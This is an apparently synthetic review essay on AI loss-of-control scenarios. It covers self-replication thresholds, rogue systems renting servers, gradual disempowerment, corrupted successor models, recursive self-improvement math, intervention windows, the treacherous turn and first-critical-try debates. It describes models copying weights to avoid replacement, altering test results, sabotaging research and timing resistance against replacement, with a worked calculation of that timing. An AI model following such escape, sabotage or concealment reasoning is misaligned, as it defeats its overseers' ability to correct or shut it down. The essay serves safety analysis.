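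The experiment measured capability, so it cannot show whether a model would try to replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues review earlier experiments in which models tried to copy their weights, for example after learning that they would be replaced. The experimenters had set up the situations that triggered these attempts, so the results do not establish that current models have a lasting motive to replicate.

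A simple condition determines whether copies multiply or die out. If each copy makes k attempts to create another before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of copies tends to grow when

k × p > 1.

Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy that survived for ten days would make 240 attempts, so the copies would multiply even if only one attempt in 200 succeeded. If defenders removed each copy after two hours, the copies would multiply only if more than half of the attempts succeeded. In either case, a shortage of suitable machines would eventually stop the growth. By removing copies quickly enough, defenders can shrink the population without finding every copy at once, but they still have to find them all eventually to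 eliminate the system.

Developers have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules even as models have got better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy initially listed autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

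### Money and computing power of its own

A copy of an AGI system on a stolen server lasts until the owner notices it. Copies on rented servers are harder to spot, because a system that pays its bills looks like any other customer. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), an opinion essay, describes an AGI system that earns money, rents servers for copies of itself, and hires or persuades people to work with it. The essay compares this system to invasive species such as the cane toad, which are extremely hard to eradicate once established.

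The comparison understates how much an AI system needs. Cane toads can live in many places, but a large model needs expensive processors, most of them in data centres that people own and can disconnect. Gruetzemacher argues that an advanced system operating at global scale would also depend on factories and autonomous robots. A system with nothing but money would still have to rent processors, and their owners could cut it off if they knew which customer it was.

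Money makes the system harder to remove. If one cloud company closes its account, it can pay another, so companies can no longer stop it by acting separately. Suppliers and employees who earn a living from the system also have a reason to keep it running, whether or not they know what it is. Controlling factories and robots would make the system even harder to remove, because it could then repair and replace its own hardware. UK AISI found that models struggled to obtain and keep computers, which suggests that in late 2025 they could not yet operate independently.

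### When nobody can afford to switch it off

A system can become very hard to remove even if it never hides or copies itself. Barrett and colleagues distinguish decisive loss of control, an open and quick takeover, from accumulative loss of control, in which vulnerabilities build up until something triggers the loss. In gradual disempowerment, an idea Gruetzemacher takes from Kulveit and colleagues, people rely on AI for so long that they lose skills they need to survive, control over infrastructure, or the ability to decide together to shut the systems off. Gruetzemacher calls this kind of loss over years "slow capture".

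Suppose a region's hospitals hand their scheduling, drug orders and test analysis to one system. In the first year, staff could return to the old methods within a day. Five years later, the people who knew those methods have left, and the hospitals treat 30% more patients with the same number of staff. Shutting the system down would now mean turning patients away for months. At each step a manager made a reasonable choice based on better results, and nobody decided to give up the option of switching the system off.

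Such choices can lead to what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, advanced AI systems have enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could acquire them by themselves, and only a catalyst is missing. The catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Solving alignment would not remove the danger, because it is difficult to ensure in advance that a system will never malfunction. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring society to this state unless people manage that pressure well, and they think it very likely that society would face a loss-of-control threat at some point.

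This conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a catalyst stayed at 1% a year, the total chance would be about 40% over fifty years and 63% over a century. If it started at 1% but fell by a tenth every year, the total would never reach 10%. Stix and colleagues think that society would have to keep the danger in check permanently, using tests, monitoring, limits on deployment and emergency plans. These precautions would be enough only if they improved faster than the systems' capabilities and access grew.

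The essay in AI Frontiers describes a later stage, when people call for regulation after a series of strange events, but no human institution can change course quickly and AI systems argue persuasively on their own behalf. For this to happen, institutions would have to lose that ability nearly everywhere at about the same time. Dependence on AI would not cause this by itself, because a hospital with a second supplier can drop a faulty system. But switching does not help if both systems have the same fault because they were built with help from the same faulty model.

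### Corrupted successors

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". A misaligned system in such a role might try to pass on its own aims to its successor, or only leave faults that make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

Suppose a company starts using model A internally in March. Model A helps train model B, which the company releases in June, and B helps train C, which it releases in September. In October an engineer discovers that A had been altering test results since April. Shutting down A achieves little, because the company has already replaced it. B and C are now suspect, and so is the monitoring software that A helped write. To be confident of a repair, the company has to return to its models, code and test results from March and redo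 months of work with weaker tools, while customers continue to rely on B and C.

The company could ask C to inspect B, but the result may be uninformative. Suppose the engineers estimate a 20% chance that A's tampering affected both models, and that an affected C would never report the fault. C would then report nothing wrong whether both models were sound or both were faulty, so the chance would remain 20%. If an independent reviewer that catches 90% of such faults found nothing, the chance would fall to about 2%. Corrupted successors are the hardest case because the tools used to inspect them may also be corrupted. Someone removing rogue copies from outside servers can at least trust their search tools.

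Evidence about this danger is thin. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR warned that undetected sabotage at AI developers could weaken people's later ability to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. METR did not assess sabotage in general for that model because it had struggled to decide which kinds to cover, and a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. It relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it had not verified, that the company was not using the model for critical safety or evaluation work. None of these assessments reports a model that corrupted its successor.

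The 2024 essay *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* places the danger at roughly human-level capability, so it does not depend on superintelligence. Such a system could damage a test more easily than it could pass on its aims to a successor, because its developers themselves cannot reliably give a model the aims they choose. Later training might also remove its influence. But a successor with different wrong aims would be no easier to correct. Repair also takes more work with every generation that the company trains before it discovers the fault, and more generations fit into the same delay when each one is shorter.

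## How fast could AI systems improve themselves?

In the example of the corrupted successors, the company released a new model every three months, and each model helped to train the next. In this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

Researchers disagree about how much of the work AI systems must do before the term applies. UK AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, notes that the term often refers to full automation, with no human intervention. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord also counts cases where people still do almost all the work. By his definition, the self-improvement loop is already running, and what matters is how strongly each round of improvement speeds up the next.

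### The standard model

Most mathematical treatments begin with one equation for the capability A of the best AI system:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the rate at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how much a better system speeds up further improvement. The table starts from A = 1 with k = 0.5 per year.

| r | Type of growth | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 4 years |
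|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.50 | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.18 | 4.00 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.59 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.00 | 20.00 | No finite value |

When r is between 0 and 1, better systems speed up progress, but the percentage gained each year falls. When r is exactly 1, the percentage stays constant. When r is above 1, the percentage rises with capability, and A passes every finite level before a specific date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the last row, that date is two years after the start.

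Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Populations grow exponentially until overcrowding slows them, and an intelligence explosion would likewise reach some limit that the equation omits. The equation could still describe most of the growth before that limit correctly.

### How returns to research determine r

To estimate r, Ord and others borrow a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

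dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ their individual productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, reflects duplicated effort, because doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles their output. The exponent β reflects ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

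Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently they use computing power. A fixed stock of computers C then does the work of L = C × A researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β), so r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore explosive if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of ideas slows it. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then when efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the harder ideas multiply it by 2^−0.5, or 0.71. The growth rate therefore rises by 23%, and r is 1.3. If β were 1.2, the same doubling would lower the growth rate by 24%.

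Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, use r for a different quantity, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's notation this is roughly λ/β, so the example above gives 1.6 instead of 1.3. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, but their values are not interchangeable.

Real values seem to lie close to this threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs such as staff and computers have also roughly tripled. The ratio of the two growth rates, an estimate of λ/β, is then about 1. A small error in either rate would be enough to move the estimate across the threshold. Eth and Davidson conclude from the evidence that a loop of fully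 automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing workforce of researchers who all stay at the same level of intelligence. He regards the model as a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The standard equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if a system could use each small gain immediately. In practice, a company has to finish training a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote.

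Suppose that capability starts at 1 and grows continuously, at a yearly rate equal to its square. It then approaches infinity as the first year ends. If capability instead grows in year-long rounds, each adding the square of the current level, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is still very fast, but capability remains finite at any given date. The same is true for any formula for the gain per round, as long as each gain is finite and rounds have a minimum length.

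An asymptote therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Writing Tₙ for the length of round n, Ord proves that capability has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- Capability would eventually pass every level if the rounds continued forever.

The first condition requires the total time for all rounds to be finite, which shrinking rounds don't guarantee. If rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if capability multiplies enormously each time. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is finite, and a gain of only 1/n in each round is enough to produce an asymptote.

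The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do the work needed for the next doubling. They now work twice as fast, so that doubling takes one year, and the one after it takes six months. The table compares this with a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

| Years since the start | Speed, no minimum | Speed, three-month minimum |
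|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | No finite limit | 32 |
| 4.75 | – | 256 |

With a minimum doubling time, speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year, instead of becoming infinite at a finite time. That is hardly reassuring, since doubling every two years, the original pace, would have multiplied speed by only about 5 after 4.75 years.

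Ord thinks it very likely that each round of self-improvement takes some minimum amount of time. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. Rewriting an agent's scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, can take seconds, but a fixed model that rewrote only its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements. Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might have four phases: exponential growth at the pace of human research, a period in which the growth rate climbs as AI takes over, much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

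Rising growth rates alone do not show what kind of curve a process is following. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and continued that pattern, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but never reach a vertical asymptote. Doubling times can mislead in the same way, because they shrink when each round of improvement achieves more, even if the rounds take as long as before. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times, meaning how long each round takes.

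### How many years of progress in one?

For people trying to keep control, whether progress has an asymptote matters less than how much progress happens before they can react. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up has no asymptote but would still produce a decade of human-paced progress every year.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how much progress would come from better software alone, with no additional computers, once a system can fully automate AI research. It was published by Forethought, the research organisation that also published Ord's paper. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of progress in under one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time at about 20%.

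A "year of progress" here means a year at recent rates, which reflect both better software and more computers, so the estimates are more extreme than they first appear. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold. Over three years, the combined gain is a factor of roughly 1,700 to 3,400. To match this in one year without new computers, software would have to improve about seven times as fast as usual. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require software to improve more than twenty times as fast as usual.

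The probabilities come from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up from automating research, the rate at which returns diminish, and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve. The third is the most speculative. To estimate it, one author asked various people how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain, then had others review their guesses. In a comment below the post, the same author accepts that these limits are far more uncertain than the simulation assumes, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The 20% is best read as a considered guess, which could be too low even if the model is right.

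### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

These estimates are less convincing if research is limited by something other than thinking. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes time and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which staff spend four thinking and programming and six waiting for experiments. An AI system that did the thinking and programming a hundred times faster would shorten the project to just over six weeks, a speed-up of 1.7, and an even faster system would save almost no more time. The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If the system needed only half as many, the project would take about three weeks, a speed-up of 3.3.

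One attempt to measure how far good judgement can replace experiments, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could instead ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both, which would be cheap. The best test would randomly vary how many researchers and computers each team gets, but that would be expensive.

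Researchers could also run smaller experiments, but this works only if the results carry over to large models. Cunningham and colleagues mention evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models (about 2.5x per year) than for small ones (1.5x). Some improvements may therefore be detectable only in large experiments, which few can afford.

Training time is a separate obstacle to rapid self-improvement. Eth and Davidson accept that training a system from scratch takes months, but find that possible workarounds could still permit a runaway loop. One is for each system to make the next training run a little faster, which directly shortens the time between generations. Nobody expects this to continue indefinitely, and Ord expects the time to settle at some minimum.

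Progress may also come in spurts if AI systems are good at only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same. If AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by almost half and then stays there until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in running existing models more efficiently. Some of these tasks have limited room for improvement. For example, software that already gets 50% of the possible performance from a chip can at most double it.

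A shortage of computers may not last, because more capable systems earn money that pays for more chips. This feedback loop depends on factories and power stations, so it is slower than one that runs entirely in software and would be easier for outsiders to see.

### What researchers have measured

A loop can speed up research without being able to keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues speak of self-sustaining acceleration when progress in AI capabilities would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute, stopped growing. Their condition for it is the product of three terms:

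(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The first term is the ratio from the previous estimate, about 1. The third term uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability that combines many benchmark results into a single score. Data on past models imply a value of about 6.5 for this term, so tripling efficiency adds roughly seven points to the index. The loop can then sustain itself only if the second term exceeds 1/6.5, which means each additional point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

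Cunningham and colleagues use the speed-ups that engineers report to estimate a figure of around 9% since the launch of coding agents. The product is then about 0.6, so each gain in efficiency leads to a smaller further gain, and the loop adds to progress without sustaining it. They call the calculation very rough and say the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to the first term. By one recent estimate in their review, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. If nothing else changed, that would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But companies have also sharply increased the computing power they devote to coding agents, which counts as additional research effort and raises the threshold. The September calculation is weak evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by then, and much weaker evidence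 that it will not do so soon.

METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential research, interviews and unreleased models at Anthropic for an assessment published on 5 November 2026. It found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If that share is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

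METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training. This is consistent with the September calculation, because people and AI systems working together can nearly double the pace of progress while the company adds staff and computers, yet the loop may still be too weak to keep accelerating without these additions. However, METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles that would slow progress in the coming year.

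*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives reasons for caution about METR's report. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The report also appeared two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market launch, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. None of this makes the result wrong, but outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80%. The result is also not fully independent of the September calculation, since Cunningham works at METR.

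OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Task length for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average across such different tasks is a poor guide to when agents could do the whole job.

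OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that answer implies that agents make each remaining person at least 1.7 times as productive. But the trade was hypothetical, and people's impressions of their own productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and roughly 4 times at Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. The gap between eight times the code and 1.9 times the progress suggests that much of the extra code contributes little to making models more capable.

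People still direct AI research and development. In a RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and no developer that systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) reviews the published experiments and similarly concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones, but that no study has established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

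Companies have become bolder in describing AI self-improvement. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, reports that OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" in AI self-improvement in November, and quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". A developer's classification depends on its own threshold, so it can't replace a measurement of how fast AI systems are improving.

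Nobody knows what A should be, which is a problem for all these measurements. Ord uses the example of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. The time horizon could become infinite if a system did every task of the tested kind with perfect reliability, but the system might still be unable to learn from experience as people do. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish a narrow acceleration, in skills that help to improve algorithms, from a broad one that transforms the economy. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because programming is among the skills most likely to improve and would help a system evade control.

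### Would a misaligned system avoid improving itself?

The models discussed so far assume that AI systems will build better successors once they can. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable system would threaten its predecessor for the same reasons it would threaten people. When he writes that a system "fears" its successor, he means only that it would act as if it did.

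If a system that has learned to make paper clips builds a more capable one, and each gets credit only for its own paper clips, the new system becomes a stronger competitor for the same steel. The old system might try to avoid this by giving both the same objective, so that neither could succeed without the other. According to Salib, this would fail because training can instil a goal that was only correlated with the rewarded one. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests in a world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every available key before opening the last chest.

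The paper clip system may likewise have learned to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would do better on the objective both were trained on, but it would fail by the old system's own goals because it would use up metal that could have been bent. The old system could not simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

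Salib considers two ways around this. A system could make exact copies of itself, which would share its goals. But if the system's goal is to bend metal itself, rather than for metal to be bent, each copy would want the metal for itself. The system could also run on faster hardware. He thinks this is less risky for the system, although building chip factories would give people more chances to notice what it was doing.

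Whether a system holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Most people can follow the argument that a misaligned AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib expects AI systems to acquire the abilities in the same order. He predicts that, if the systems could decide, progress would level off at around human ability until someone solved alignment. A system that learned to align its successors first would have no reason to stop, but Salib argues that alignment would then have to be an easy problem, which people would probably solve too.

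AI systems have since begun to speed up AI research, although nobody has solved alignment. This does not refute Salib's argument, which concerns systems that choose for themselves whether to improve. He explicitly excludes tools that people use to improve AI, and warns that people could push capabilities past the safe plateau without self-improving systems. Nearly everything now happening at the developers falls under that exclusion, because staff choose the research and agents carry it out. As long as that continues, his argument offers little reassurance.

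A system inside a company also cannot avoid being replaced by refusing to help build its successor. Salib himself notes that developers tend to stop running obsolete models. The system might therefore prefer a successor it had helped to shape, even if it could align that successor only imperfectly, to one it had not.

The system could instead try to prevent any successor. Salib suggests that capable systems might work together to slow human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results, which he presents as a way they might save people from superintelligence. But the developer would be facing sabotage by a system that was already deceiving its staff, and this could slow safety research as well as other work.

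The argument is most persuasive for a system that has escaped and no longer has a developer making decisions for it. Such a system might spread without trying to build anything more capable than itself, so its pursuers would face more copies but not smarter ones. However, if it expected others to build a stronger system anyway, it would have a reason to accept the risk first, like a team in the race model. Salib answers that AI systems might cooperate more easily than people, for example by showing one another their code, and that few would be able to improve themselves at first. Both conditions would have to last while companies continued to train new models.

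## How much time would humans have to intervene?

The time humans have to intervene runs from when trouble first becomes visible to when control becomes impossible. Estimating its length requires knowing how capable the system is at each of those points and how fast it improves between them.

### From doubling times to correction windows

Suppose capability doubles four times between those two levels. If every doubling takes four months, the window is 16 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the window is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 months. If the first takes four weeks and the rest halve in the same way, it is 7.5 weeks.

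The four doublings are an assumption. Nobody has measured either level, and the number of doublings between them also depends on how one measures capability. If the first doubling takes a time d, each later one takes q times as long as the one before, and there are n doublings, the window is

W = d × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

The table shows how the window changes with n.

| Doublings | 4 months each | From 4 months, each 20% shorter | From 4 months, each half as long | From 4 weeks, each half as long |
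|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 7.2 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 16 months | 11.8 months | 7.5 months | 7.5 weeks |
| 6 | 24 months | 14.8 months | 7.9 months | 7.9 weeks |
| 8 | 32 months | 16.6 months | 8.0 months | 8.0 weeks |

If every doubling takes the same time, eight doublings give people twice as long to intervene as four. If the first takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, eight doublings give them only about two weeks more than four, and the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings follow. The halving cannot continue forever if, as Ord expects, each round of self-improvement has a minimum length. If no doubling could take less than a month, eight would take 12 months.

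Late detection also uses up a larger share of the available time when growth accelerates. If people notice the trouble only after capability has doubled once, they have 12 of the 16 months left at the steady pace, but only 3.5 months left in the 7.5-month case. If they also miss the second doubling in the 7.5-month case, they have six weeks left.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they last. The research group AI Impacts lists his three ranges of duration, and the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* notes that a takeoff's speed affects which responses are feasible.

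| Takeoff | Duration | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Adapt as it happens, with time to create new laws and institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions and tools they already have, with little time to test new ones |
| Fast | Minutes to days | Rely on whatever they prepared beforehand |

Bostrom writes that in a fast takeoff, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a forum essay, calls it absurd that research could take AI from clearly below human level to clearly above it in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects do not work that quickly. The objection is strong for any improvement that requires training a new model. But the time available to intervene can be much shorter than the takeoff, because a system that takes two years to become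 superintelligent might need only an afternoon to copy itself to outside machines.

The windows in the first table run from six weeks to 32 months, which is roughly the range of a moderate takeoff, but that range covers very different situations. In 16 months, a company could train a replacement model and a legislature might pass a law. In 7.5 weeks, both would have to rely on existing plans and legal powers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that society as a whole would, by default, have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

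Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed defining takeoff speed by its effect on the economy. In his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. A slow takeoff in this sense could therefore be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Christiano expects takeoff to be slow because he thinks AI systems somewhat weaker than the most powerful ones will already have transformed the economy.

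The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and its output grows fivefold each year, while all other output stays constant. Starting from 100, total output after each of the next four years is 104, 124, 224 and 724. The first one-year doubling begins soon after the second year, when output is only about a third higher than at the start, so there is no four-year doubling before it. The takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout. Someone watching economic statistics for a sign of trouble would have seen growth of just 4% in the first year.

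### The treacherous turn

The first sign of misalignment might come late if the system makes what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, behaving well until resistance would probably succeed. Its aims do not have to change, so its developer might see no difference until it acts.

But such a system may also have a reason to act early. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success if it resists now and would have a 90% chance a year from now. If there is a 50% chance that its developer will have replaced it by then, waiting gives it a 45% chance of success overall, so it waits. If the chance of replacement is 95%, waiting gives it only a 4.5% chance, so it does better to resist now. It will then probably fail, and people will learn that it was misaligned.

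Rapid replacement of models could therefore make early, clumsy attempts more common. Such attempts are less likely if a system expects its successor to share its aims, because the successor could then wait on its behalf. A system might also act early by mistake, because it overestimates its chances or cannot hide its plans well. A successful treacherous turn requires a system to understand that people may correct it, plan over a long period and conceal its plans. A system that lacks one of these abilities is likely to give itself away.

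### The argument for one critical try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people will get only one chance to make a sufficiently powerful system safe. Their argument has three steps:

1. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to escape and take control.
2. The methods then have to work on a system that is strong enough to do so, which is a different situation from any of the tests.
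3. If they fail on that system, nobody will be in a position to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky called this the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and compared it to an episode in the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used sigmoid functions, which transmit training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually discovered that a much simpler function, max(x, 0), works far better. Yudkowsky expects people to make the first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids, because they will not have had decades of trial and error to find the simple methods that work. He thinks people could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries.

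The middle part of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about how a disaster might happen. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Sable reasons in vectors of numbers instead of words, so staff cannot simply read its reasoning. While working on a large set of mathematical problems for Galvanic, Sable secretly plans its escape, and copies of it eventually run outside the company's control. A virus designed by Sable then causes a pandemic in several waves, giving people many kinds of cancer. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and give it more computers, so they come to depend on Sable.

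Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares present the story of Sable as only one example of what could happen. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on parables, analogies and this fictional AI instead of evidence. The criticism is fair in Sable's case, because a story with so many specific steps is very unlikely to come true and can't establish how likely disaster is by other routes. The story does explain how a treacherous turn could lead to entrenchment. According to AI in Context's notes on its video version, some of Sable's abilities, including its reasoning in vectors, go beyond today's most powerful models but could plausibly exist within a few years.

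Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) draws on real failures. In 1982, NASA sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to help preserve its ageing battery. Engineers had made the software updatable so that they could fix mistakes, but this update accidentally overwrote the code that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. A faulty AI update that disabled monitoring or shutdown controls would similarly remove the company's means of correcting the mistake.

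NASA lost the Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines during the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine was restarted. Engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced those 11 months. Yudkowsky thinks developers will face the same difficulty with a system that can take control, because they cannot safely give it a real chance to do so in a test.

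His third example is the fall of France in 1940. French commanders calculated that German forces would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, enough time to bring up French troops. The Germans came through faster. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but France could not learn from the first battalions and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived.

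A commenter on *Irretrievability* says that in all three cases, something went off course faster than people could correct it. The Viking engineers lost their only means of correction, the Mars Observer engineers could not see the problem, and the French misjudged both their enemy's speed and their own. This is close to comparing response time with the correction window. A try is critical when making it is likely to prevent another. A second commenter points out that a try made under a deadline need not be critical. If an approaching asteroid leaves time for two deflection missions, people can learn from the first and try again.

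### The reply that weaker systems will fail first

Christiano agrees that there may be a first critical try, but argues that people can learn a great deal before it from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, adds that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers several chances to improve their methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also argues in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that people can still learn from failures that do not destroy them, and might catch AI systems attempting to take over.

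A warning shot is an incident serious enough to reveal the danger but mild enough to recover from. People then find the cause, change their methods and check that the next system no longer has the fault, a process called corrective feedback. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) judged that people would probably contain the problem even if misaligned systems had already sought power in ways that caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. He gave a 40% chance that the problem would instead grow until humanity was permanently disempowered.

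Some developers plan to rely on corrective feedback. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy for early AGI in which developers give top priority to safeguards that let them change course after building or deploying a misaligned model. A developer following this strategy can get alignment wrong at first, provided it catches the fault while its means of correction still work. The Viking 1 engineers could update their lander until one update made further updates impossible.

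People also get difficult things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in safer settings that were similar enough to the real one to give them confidence. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that no safe setting may be similar enough. He also argues that some critical tries are avoidable. He connects a first critical try to the first time AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. People can avoid one kind of critical try by never letting any single system reach that position. He considers this harder when superhuman agents work throughout the economy, since many systems might together have the power that none has alone.

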